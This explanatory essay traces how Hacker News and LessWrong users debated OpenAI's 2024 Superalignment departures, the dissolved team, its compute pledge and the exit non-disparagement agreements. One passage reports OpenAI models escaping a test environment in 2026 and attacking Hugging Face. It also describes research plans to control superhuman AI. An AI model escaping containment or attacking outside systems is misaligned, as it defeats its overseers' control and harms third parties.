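# How Hacker News discussed OpenAI's Superalignment departures and exit agreements in 2024

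## Hacker News, OpenAI and the Superalignment team before May 2024

Hacker News (HN) is a link-sharing and discussion site whose readers are mainly programmers and startup workers. It is owned by Y Combinator (YC), which invests in young companies. In May 2024 HN's users argued over a run of bad news from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's Superalignment team, left. OpenAI dissolved the team, which had worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Then the news site Vox reported that departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had close ties to HN, having run YC for five years and announced some of the site's rules himself.

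### How a story rises and falls

Any user can submit a link, and other users' upvotes add up to the story's points. Stories can't be downvoted, so a reader who dislikes one can only ignore it, complain in the comments or flag it.

According to Hacker News's official FAQ, the basic formula for ranking front-page stories divides points by a power of the time since submission, so stories sink unless they keep getting votes. If that power were 2, a story three times as old as another would need nine times the points to rank level with it. The same formula orders the comments in a thread. User flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, weightings for particular accounts or sites, and moderators' decisions also affect rankings. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), an outside analysis, charted the top 60 stories through one November day and found that penalties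 often kept the story with the highest raw score out of first place.

A flag is a user's report that something does not belong on HN. Enough flags can kill a post, which hides it from everyone except users who have turned on a setting to see dead posts. Other users can then "vouch" for it, and enough vouches restore it. Moderators can also cancel flags they think are unfair.

In *How Hacker News stays interesting* (2019), James Fisher described how these moderation tools affected his post "My parents are Flat-Earthers", a history of conspiracy theories in his family. After someone submitted it, the post stayed at the top for about an hour, then dropped abruptly to position 26. Fisher first suspected a conspiracy. He wrote to the moderators, who quickly replied that a moderator had penalized the post, the overheated-discussion detector had then kicked in, and users had also flagged it. The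 moderator added that the aim was to dampen the kind of discussion such articles produce, not to judge the article.

Fisher had heard that the detector is triggered when a thread has more comments than points, which fits his thread's 211 comments and 173 points. He came to approve of the decision and called it closer to curation than censorship. The drop had three causes, but outsiders could see only the drop itself, and Fisher could tell the causes apart only because he asked.

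The site's lead moderator, who posts as dang, has confirmed that the detector lowers a thread's rank and that moderators turn the penalty off for particularly substantive discussions. Writing about stories on Elon Musk in February 2025, dang said that when users keep killing stories on a major ongoing topic, the flags usually come from a coalition of users who oppose the stories politically and users who want to stop quarrels from taking over the site. According to dang, neither group could kill the stories alone.

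### Altman, Y Combinator and the moderators' rule

Altman was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, and HN policy was part of the job. In *An Update on Hacker News*, posted in November 2014, he told users that it now took fewer flags to kill an inappropriate comment. He also said the team had briefly experimented with killing comments that collected enough downvotes, but stopped after users objected that this punished unpopular opinions too harshly. The following spring, in *New Hacker News Guideline*, Altman (2015) introduced the instruction to "avoid gratuitous negativity", meaning negativity that adds nothing of substance.

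The most relevant of these posts is Altman's *Two HN Announcements* (September 2015), which moved HN out of YC's investment branch and made it an autonomous unit with "full editorial independence". The head of the site would report directly to Altman, who would later be the subject of the OpenAI stories, but could report to YC's Board of Overseers instead.

By May 2024 Altman had been gone from Y Combinator for five years, but a financial tie remained. Gruber (2026) recounts that YC Research, an offshoot of Y Combinator, seeded OpenAI in 2016, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in December 2023 that Altman held an indirect stake in OpenAI through YC. Altman confirmed the indirect interest under oath in May 2026 (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). The size of YC's stake is less certain. An unnamed source told Gruber that YC owns about 0.6%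 of OpenAI, which would be worth over $5 billion at the company's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The stake gives YC, which owns HN, a reason to care how OpenAI looks, but it is not evidence that anyone at HN acted on that interest.

The moderators' standing answer to this suspicion is that they moderate "less, not more" when a story is about YC or a YC startup, which dang has called "literally the first rule of HN moderation". In the same comment, he explained that moderators had begun to push down repetitive customer complaints about YC companies too, though still less than complaints about other firms. It is a bit unclear whether OpenAI counts as a YC startup under this rule, because its seed money came from a YC offshoot.

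The rule applies only to moderators, not to HN's software or the users who flag stories. In 2026 dang described a story involving a YC startup that had missed the front page because it triggered HN's detector for voting rings (groups of accounts that vote together). The moderators removed the penalty once they found out about it. A story that embarrasses a YC company can therefore fall in the rankings without any action by a moderator, and it may stay down until somebody notices.

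### The Superalignment team and the 20% promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to steer or control it. The standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They expected this method to fail once models were much smarter than their supervisors, because people would no longer be able to judge the answers.

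The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing power to let it do much of the remaining work. They wanted to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside a model, and finally test the whole pipeline on models they had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team together. The goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", by mid-2027. According to a footnote, a solution had to include evidence that would convince other researchers that the problem was solved.

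OpenAI promised the compute twice in the announcement, in different words. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it again promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far, but added "over the next four years" and gave a wider purpose, solving superintelligence alignment as a whole. In the next sentence, it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said many other teams would contribute.

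The opening suggests that the Superalignment team would get the computing power, but the later wording would let OpenAI also count what other teams used for alignment. Both versions tie the 20% to what the company had secured by July 2023, so the natural reading is a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, that amount would be 2% of the new total. "Secured" is also vague, because it could include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. There was no yearly schedule, so on a literal reading the company could have left most of the use to the fourth year and still kept its promise.

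Few people at the time read the pledge as limited to the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", and Leike did not encourage them to. In a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he omitted that important qualifier, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount." Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work later told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the allocation.

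HN's interest in the research itself was modest. vagabund submitted *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and the thread reached 149 points and 201 comments. In the opening comment, wavemode doubted the premise, arguing that training language models on the outputs of human intelligence will not reproduce that intelligence, just as nobody can forecast the weather from a record of which days were rainy without data on air currents and fronts. A reader who agrees has little reason to worry about controlling superintelligent language models, or to mind much if a company stops funding the work.

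### The firing of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever was a member of that board (Fortune, 2023), and Bloomberg reported his testimony that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Three days after the firing, he said that he "deeply regrets" his actions and threatened to quit, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported. Employees protested, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Sutskever's position at the company was therefore in question six months before he left.

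Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a list of HN submissions about the company, shows 5,710 points for the board's announcement. The launch of GPT-4 eight months earlier had received 4,091. OpenAI's own post on Altman's return got only 708, but that is a poor measure of interest in his return. The list appears to count only links to OpenAI's own site, and the company published that post on 30 November, about a week after the news was out.

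While the post about Sam Altman's firing was still gaining votes, the HN user soneca pointed out in *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?* that it had become the third most upvoted in the site's history, ahead of the death of Steve Jobs. Another user, crazygringo, replied that the average front-page story had 62.68 votes in the week Jobs died and 145.54 in the week of the firing, a factor of 2.32, so the 4,338 votes for Jobs were equivalent to about 10,073 in 2023. This adjustment explains why the firing outranked Jobs's death, but not why it got more votes than everything else from its own period, which soneca said was his real question.

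DavidSJ probably gave the best explanation of why Altman's dismissal drew so much attention on HN. It came without warning in a very successful year, the board all but accused Altman of serious wrongdoing, and the news exposed a split inside the company over the existential risks of AI. Others were interested for a more practical reason, because their products ran on OpenAI's models and they feared that new leadership would cut off access. Several pointed to Altman's ties to the HN community. abetusk called HN "the water cooler of the startup and Silicon Valley world" and described the affair as office gossip about a man many users knew. At some point users flagged the thread, which had 129 points, and crazygringo could not see why.

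Some of the guesses now look wrong. One user, wood_spirit, reasoned that Altman must have done something criminal, open to litigation or extremely disloyal, and expected investors to avoid him. Another, _sword, described two theories then in circulation. One was that Altman had hidden a breakthrough or pushed development at a pace that scared the board, and the other was that the board disliked how commercial the company had become. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former board members cited what Bloomberg reported as a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Their account is closer to that of tqwhite, who had written in the thread that most of the theories were overthinking and that Altman had apparently been lying to his directors.

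Hacker News users' sympathies were already divided. The user blablabla123 thought this seemed to be the first time a big technology company had fired its chief executive over ethics, while jxi saw the firing as the work of inexperienced outsiders with no stake in the business.

None of this seems to have reduced HN's interest in OpenAI's products. On 13 May 2024, one day before the departures began, the announcement of the GPT-4o model drew 3,138 points, the fourth-highest total on the Plushcap list.

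### Vested equity and profit participation units

Much of the later argument concerned how OpenAI paid its staff. Startups usually give employees equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, gradually over several years. Many companies also have a "cliff", a first year in which nothing vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the first quarter vests after twelve months. With a grant of 400 units over four years, an employee who resigns after ten months leaves with nothing, while one who resigns after two years has 200 vested units and, at an ordinary company, keeps them. OpenAI dropped its cliff only in December 2025.

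OpenAI gave staff equity in the form of profit participation units (PPUs) instead of the usual stock units and options, as Sherwood News explains. A PPU is a claim on future profits, which might never exist. Holders couldn't sell PPUs on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which investors buy from employees. Victor and Woo reported on one that let some staff cash out in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. An employee could therefore own vested units worth a great deal on paper and still depend on OpenAI's goodwill to get anything for them.

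### What a thread is evidence of

An HN thread is a good record of an argument. Anyone can read soneca's comparison with Jobs, the correction from crazygringo and soneca's reply to the point about inflation, and judge who argued better. But a thread is poor evidence of what programmers in general believed, because commenters are self-selected and most readers don't comment. abetusk guessed that most of HN's highest-scoring users had some affiliation with Y Combinator, but gave no count.

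Points are a weak measure of what Hacker News users thought of a story. Users cannot downvote stories, and they may upvote one out of approval, alarm or just a wish to see the discussion. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach found that negative posts in his sample averaged 35.6 points, against 28 overall, but he could not tell whether negativity attracted the votes or controversial subjects attracted both negativity and votes.

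Impressions of the site's mood are even less reliable. In 2026, dang argued that HN is "a statistical cloud" in which readers notice the comments they dislike and give them extra weight, so people on opposite sides each become certain that the site is against them. johnfn replied that this could not fully explain reactions to AI. He said nobody had ever attacked his ability as an engineer for liking TypeScript, but people did so over AI. dang answered that more people feel more strongly about AI. If dang is right, the users who argued about OpenAI in May 2024 were disproportionately those who already cared a great deal, on one side or the other.

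## The departures, Leike's criticism and the end of the team, 14 to 17 May 2024

On 14 May, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would take over as chief scientist. Altman told staff in a message that Sutskever and OpenAI "are going to part ways" and that this made him very sad. In his own farewell, Sutskever called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". He said he was confident that it would build "both safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, under the leadership of Altman, Pachocki, company president Greg Brockman and technology chief Mira Murati. He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally.

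Leike's announcement came hours later. It read, in full, "I resigned".

For the next three days, people knew that Sutskever and Leike had resigned, but neither had stated a complaint. Sutskever's exit looked like a delayed result of the events of November 2023, when he had voted to fire Altman. The New York Times wrote that he had stayed on as an employee but never returned to work. A commenter in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many users study the risks of AI, disputed this and said Sutskever had been working remotely.

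Leike had not sat on the board, so his reasons were harder to guess. Gizmodo found that his name was missing from an early copy of the November 2023 letter in which more than 700 employees backed Altman and Brockman. The copy also lacked the names of Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, two other Superalignment team members who had since left. All three may have signed later, but the copy suggests that Leike was at best slow to take Altman's side six months before he quit.

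On Friday 17 May Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts. The same day OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research groups. John Schulman, another cofounder, would apparently lead that work.

### Leike's complaints and OpenAI's reply

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted much more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society, and he worried that OpenAI was not on course to get these right. His complaint was about how much safety work is enough, and OpenAI's leaders could have disagreed in good faith without breaking any promise.

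Leike's complaint about computing power was more concrete. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made it harder and harder to finish crucial research. Someone on the team similarly told TechCrunch that requests for compute were often denied. People who later spoke to Fortune went further than Leike, saying that the team never received its promised 20%. These statements could all be true, and the pledge's loose timetable left OpenAI room to deny that it had broken its word.

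Leike's broadest charge was that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". It covered the whole company and a much longer period than the compute shortage. He gave no example, so outsiders could accept it only on trust. The case for trusting him was that he had run the work in question and was giving up his job to say so. Fortune (2024) quoted an OpenAI researcher, Carroll Wainwright, who wrote that nobody had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe.

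Altman's first answer was conciliatory, saying "he's right we have a lot more to do". A longer reply, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, followed on 18 May, signed by both Altman and Brockman. They said OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular, had put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely, and had adopted a Preparedness Framework, its procedure for judging whether a new model could cause catastrophic harm. They expected future AI systems to take actions for users instead of just answering questions. Making that safe would need "an enormous amount of foundational work", including solutions to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. They said they did not yet know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and that it was fine if this delayed products.

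Altman and Brockman's reply did not mention computing power, the 20% pledge or the team that OpenAI had just closed. The LessWrong post's author thought that it "doesn't really say anything". That is fair as a criticism of their answer to Leike, who had said that his team could not get what it needed. They responded with a list of the company's other safety work. It is a bit harsh on the reply as a whole, because accepting delays is a commitment of sorts, even without a threshold that anyone could hold the company to.

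### The thread on Sutskever's exit

The newsletter *Today in HN* (Morning, Hackers, 2024) listed the HN thread "Ilya Sutskever to leave OpenAI" ninth among the day's top stories on 15 May. It also listed Google's new Veo and Gemini Flash models and a post about GPT-4o's memory.

The launches may explain the direction the HN discussion took. On a forum on Lemmy, a network of independently run link-sharing sites, one member complained that it soon sank into "tech is great" and talk of the next revolution. The same member thought it foolish to redesign a business around a supplier that could change its prices and terms on a whim. Another member mocked a comment, apparently copied from HN, in which someone asked why AGI always has to match the best that people can do and said, "I can't diagnose anyone, yet I have GI" (general intelligence).

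Both Lemmy users clearly disliked HN's enthusiasm for AI, and a hostile reader's one-line summary is weak evidence of the balance of opinion in a whole thread. The summary doesn't describe the discussion that followed the end of the team.

### Who should be responsible for safety

In the thread under Wired's headline "OpenAI's Long-Term AI Risk Team Has Disbanded", several users drew on experience of large companies to defend the decision, or at least the principle behind it. One commenter wrote that when one team owns "value" and another owns "risk", the risk team tends to attract "navel-gazers and/or coasters" who use their authority "like a whip" and don't care whether the business succeeds. On this view, the people who ship the product should also own its risks, and management should judge them on both, pairing every measure of growth with a measure of harm.

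A commenter who claimed to have scaled organisations from tens to thousands of engineers made the case more carefully. They argued that a small central research team can help management set the standard but can't reduce risks on the ground, and shouldn't be led to believe that this is its job. They said such a team either goes too far or feels ignored, as happens with security and compliance. Leike's account of "sailing against the wind" fits this description fairly well, but it is equally consistent with the possibility that he was right about the risks and his bosses denied his team the resources it needed.

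Another commenter compared OpenAI to a car manufacturer with one team to "make the thing go" and another for "don't kill the passengers", and said nobody would think that arrangement made sense. The commenter allowed that readers might want to leave Boeing out of the comparison. Another user replied that Boeing showed what happens when internal checks collapse under pressure to create value, and that even this could not reasonably be compared with the downside of misaligned AI.

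In the most direct reply, one user argued that a team with this job *should* ignore business value. The user wrote that a company that closes the team "that makes sure we don't kill everyone" is telling the public either that its technology is not so dangerous, and therefore not so valuable, or that it doesn't much care. A defender of the closure answered that without value there is no company and so no mission. The defender argued that a team that ignores value can end up with an incentive to destroy the company, and wrote that "that's kinda what almost happened", presumably referring to Altman's firing. The defender added that Meta, Microsoft and Google had also moved such work closer to their product teams.

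The car comparison works for harms that engineers already understand. A product team can test brakes or monitor a chatbot for abuse because the harm shows up in the product it is about to ship. The Superalignment team worked on AI systems that did not exist yet. No product team owned them, and a manager judged on this year's release has little reason to use scarce compute on a problem that may arrive several years later. The defenders never really addressed this difference, though proposing a small central research team comes close to conceding it.

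Other users wanted to move the work out of the company. One suggested paying for independent, published academic research because it would be more credible. Another preferred laws aimed at present harms, such as the EU's AI legislation, because they would bind every company. A more cynical commenter expected the burden to fall on regulators anyway, which would let shareholders "privatize upside and socialize downside".

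One user asked about the team, "Did they publish?" They had, including the weak-to-strong paper that HN had discussed earlier. A LessWrong commenter counted four of that paper's twelve authors who had now left OpenAI: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. An HN user, citing Wired's article, noted that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over alleged leaks.

### Was the danger real?

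The organisational argument depended on how dangerous the technology was, which was a problem for OpenAI's defenders. One user pointed out that Altman himself had described AI as an existential risk and wanted to restrict other people's access to it, and asked, "So which is it?"

Some users answered that OpenAI had never been sincere about the danger of AI. One wrote that nobody who had watched its AI ignore instructions and make things up could honestly believe it threatened humanity, and that the company was now big enough to "end that charade". Another suggested replacing "AGI" with "sentient-nuclear-bomb" throughout Wired's article, and said that readers might then want to see the bomb but would find only a chatbot. On this view, closing the team was just a change of marketing by a company that now had products to sell.

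A critic called this a conspiracy theory and quoted OpenAI's statement that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. Another user gave a better reply, arguing that two years earlier nobody would have believed in the results people now took for granted. AGI might appear suddenly or take decades, the user said, but if nobody paid attention, people would notice it too late. This argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and it directly addresses the point about chatbots, because the team was meant to prepare for systems much better than those of 2024.

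Later events have weakened the chatbot argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had failed to control systems that could do far more than make things up, though the incident came nowhere near human extinction.

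The law professor Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued against the marketing theory on different grounds. He said that companies with dangerous products, such as cigarette makers, usually hide the danger rather than tell customers that the product might kill everyone they know. If the warnings were only hype, he argued, then the nonprofit board, the team and the compute pledge would all have been "bizarre pieces of performance art". The HN remark that danger implies value suggests an objection he did not fully address. An AI company that warns of its product's power is also advertising it, while a cigarette maker gains nothing by saying that its cigarettes are unusually deadly.

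Another objection on HN was that alignment is impossible because people disagree about what AI should be aligned with. On this view, a company can at best align it with one group, and attempts at global alignment end in war or authoritarian rule. This is a serious problem, but Leike and Sutskever had set out to solve a different one, which was how to control a superintelligent system at all. It hardly matters whose values such a system is supposed to follow if nobody can control it.

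### LessWrong's reading

LessWrong's users mostly took the danger for granted and argued about OpenAI's motives. Some tried to work out whether Sutskever had served a six-month notice period, or whether the company had timed the news so that GPT-4o would overshadow it. One commenter called the Superalignment project "safety-washing" and was almost pleased by the resignations, because they showed everyone that the safety staff had already been powerless. Another thought OpenAI contained competing factions, and that a company interested only in its image would have spent the money on advertising and lobbying instead of niche research. The first commenter replied that if the faction that cares about image can drive the other one out, the distinction makes little practical difference. HN's defenders of the closure had asked whether a separate safety team was good management, but LessWrong's users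 were more concerned with whether the team had ever had any power.

### Where the people and the work went

Salib argued that the departures were alarming in themselves. He reasoned that OpenAI, with the strongest models and enormous resources, was arguably the best place in the world to work for someone worried about AI, so people who sincerely believed in the danger would leave only if the company had abandoned safety. He considered whether the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but rejected this because both men could have had equally prestigious jobs making AI more capable.

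Later events support his view that they were sincere but weaken the rest of the argument. Before the end of May, Leike joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to continue working on alignment. In June Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence, whose founders promised that building safe superintelligence would be "our sole focus", as quoted in Fortune (2024). By September it had raised $1 billion, or about $100 million per employee, according to Fortune (2024). Both men had good alternatives, so to leave they only needed to think they could do the work better elsewhere. That is still damning for OpenAI, but it is a less demanding condition than the one Salib set.

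Schulman also left for Anthropic in August, about three months after he had apparently taken on the Superalignment team's work. His departure is a problem for the view of HN users who thought safety would be stronger once other teams absorbed that work, because it depends on who remains to do it.

OpenAI reorganised other safety groups in the same way. Miles Brundage, its adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024, and the company split his team among other teams. In February 2026 it closed its mission alignment team, whose job was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The team's leader became "chief futurist". A spokesperson called the closure a routine reorganisation and said the other six or seven people were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, but could not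 say exactly where.

That answer shows why the HN argument is hard to settle. The Superalignment team had named leaders, a four-year deadline and a vaguely worded promise of a share of OpenAI's compute, so outsiders could ask whether it was getting what OpenAI had promised. Once the team's members are spread across the company, the work may improve or stop, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

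Accounts from former employees can help, but HN users were wary of those too. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, who had spent 14 months at OpenAI, published a largely admiring essay about the company. After ten hours the HN thread had 405 points and 222 comments, according to a copy on the reader site frontpage. The user dagorenouf wondered whether someone had planted the essay to help with recruiting, and bink thought the author almost certainly still owned shares or options. Another commenter argued that most people who write about leaving a job blame the employer to explain why they did not fit in. Anyone who accepted both suspicions would have to ignore every former employee, including Leike. The suspicion of a financial motive is weaker in his case, though, because someone with a stake in OpenAI had little to gain financially from criticizing it publicly.

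French-Owen had written that everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. A commenter agreed, but said this was true of almost every company that ends up making morally questionable decisions, because good people rationalise what they do. Another wrote, with some admiration, that Altman and his colleagues had worked hard to turn OpenAI into a product company and seemed to have succeeded. Leike had said much the same in May 2024, but as a reason for resigning.

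The latest dispute concerns the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and divided its duties among existing teams. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, reports the closure as fact. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to an 18 August update from The Next Web. If the Financial Times is right, the company has broken up the team most closely tied to the framework that Altman and Brockman cited in their reply to Leike.

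## The Vox reports on equity and silence, from 17 May 2024 onward

On the Friday that Leike gave his reasons for resigning, Vox explained why so few other former employees had spoken about their departures. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

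### How the exit terms worked

On 22 May, Vox described incorporation documents it had obtained for the holding company that handled OpenAI's staff equity. Under their terms, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Most employees had little reason to think about these documents until they left. Someone who signs a general release gives up legal claims against their employer. Companies often ask for one in return for severance pay, and it doesn't have to restrict what the person can say in public.

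The release that OpenAI gave departing employees contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which banned criticism of the company, and a non-disclosure clause that covered the agreement itself. In exchange for signing, employees could keep the equity they had already earned.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the incorporation papers allowed 60 days to sign a release. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most departing employees signed under this pressure.

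One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he could not sell them in future tender offers unless he signed. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in those offers. They also let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an employee left with vested units worth $2 million on paper.

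| Choice | What happens to the $2 million | What the employee can say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign | Keeps the units and can sell when OpenAI allows it | No criticism for life, and no mention of the agreement |
| Refuse, under the 60-day rule | Can lose all of it | Free to criticise OpenAI |
| Refuse, under the later threat | Keeps the units but can't sell them in tender offers | Free to criticise OpenAI |

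If OpenAI then held a tender offer in which each holder could sell a quarter of their units, the employee who signed could collect $500,000. The employee who refused to sign under the later threat would get nothing and have to hope for another chance to sell, such as a stock market listing. In that case, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not taken back anyone's equity.

Signing carried a financial risk too. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, described signers as having unlimited personal liability for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. On that reading, someone who signed to keep $2 million and later wrote a critical blog post could in principle owe more than $2 million.

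The representative who warned about equity also said that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, as Piper acknowledged, but they usually don't put earned pay at risk. Vox asked four experts in employment and labour law whether OpenAI's conduct was standard. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

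### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, refused to sign. He had written that he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". According to *OpenAI Exodus*, the equity he risked was about 85% of his family's net worth. If units worth $2 million were 85% of a family's wealth, losing them would leave about $350,000.

People who had signed could not safely reveal that the agreement existed, but Kokotajlo had refused to sign, so he could discuss the choice publicly under his own name. His refusal also made him unusually credible, because he had been willing to lose his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. HN users later discounted another former employee's praise of the company because he probably still held equity. One commenter who was "pretty skeptical" of the risk of an AI takeover still called Kokotajlo's behaviour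 "genuinely heroic".

Piper wrote that Kokotajlo had to give up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI later said that it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who did not sign. If that is right, the company had not cancelled his units, but he could not have known when he refused to sign that he would keep them.

### What Altman knew

OpenAI first responded after Piper's article was published. A spokesperson said the company had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

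Altman went further on 18 May, confirming that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He said it should never have been there and promised the company would not use it. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", he wrote. He called this one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, and said, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

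Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had caught it about a month earlier, and took the blame for the delay.

Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published executives' signatures on exit and incorporation documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, OpenAI's head of human resources, had signed a separation letter that plainly required the recipient to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret non-disclosure agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, providing all three signatures on the page.

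Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. They show that he had the chance to know, but chief executives sign many papers that lawyers have drafted, and his signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses or understood how staff were using them. There is a stronger case that he was responsible than that he knew. He had approved powers to cancel equity and to block sales, and his senior executives had signed the letters that used the threat. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether his statement contradicted the documents.

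Kwon's account raises another problem with the apology. If the team had noticed the provision about a month before, OpenAI had several weeks to tell former employees that their equity was safe, but it did so only after Vox had published.

Piper connected the affair to the board's complaint in November 2023 that Altman was "not consistently candid", though she gave no evidence that the directors had known about the exit terms. In 2026 the former directors testified about a pattern of dishonesty, which makes it harder to give Altman the benefit of the doubt but doesn't show what he knew about this clause.

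OpenAI went further on 22 May, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. It said it was contacting the people affected. Vox called this a huge step forward from Altman's post but pointed out that OpenAI had still not promised to let everyone sell their units, whether or not they had signed or had criticised the company. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

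### Could OpenAI have enforced the agreement?

The main legal argument against the agreement was that OpenAI gave nothing in return. A contract generally needs consideration, meaning each side must give the other something of value. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people who had not signed could probably keep both their units and their freedom to speak if they consulted a lawyer before leaving. Its author had not seen the contracts, and thought that people who had already signed might be bound by them. OpenAI could have made the agreement enforceable by offering something new in return, such as a promise not to criticise the employee.

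The documents Vox published a few days later support the argument, because the only consideration they listed was equity the employee had already earned. Under its exception for mutual clauses, OpenAI did not release the former employees who had received something in return and so would have had the hardest time getting out of the contract in court.

OpenAI could answer that the equity had always come with a condition, so an employee who signed a release was meeting the terms of the original deal, not giving something away for free. But the condition was a general release. One commenter reasoned that if the original papers did not spell out the release's terms, or required only the bare minimum, OpenAI had no power to demand silence as well, though it could trick people into thinking it did. Another asked where the terms were supposed to come from if neither side had the right to choose them.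 I think the first commenter has the stronger argument, at least as a matter of ordinary fairness, because employees can hardly have agreed to a condition that OpenAI could fill in later with whatever it liked.

Commenters also disputed whether the units belonged to the employees. In *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*, a thread on Slashdot, another discussion site popular with programmers, one reader had thought that vested stock units were personal property and wondered whether the arrangement had ever been legal. A commenter elsewhere wrote that cancelling real shares this way would be theft, and asked why profit participation units should be different.

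OpenAI's best defence is that the units were never shares. A commenter on *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, a LessWrong thread, described a unit as a contractual right instead of ownership. If so, the holder has only what the contract promises, and the contract promised units that OpenAI could cancel under certain conditions. This argument helps OpenAI in court but weakens the claim in Altman's apology that vested equity is vested, "full stop", because equity that the company can cancel at its discretion is not vested in the sense that most startup workers understand the word.

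Slashdot's readers also disagreed about whether the law already banned such agreements. One seemed to think non-disclosure agreements had just become illegal, and another corrected them, saying the recent change concerned non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for rivals. A third said that non-disparagement clauses had always been illegal in the United States, because federal labour law protects the right to talk about working conditions, and that the National Labor Relations Board had not ruled on it until 2023.

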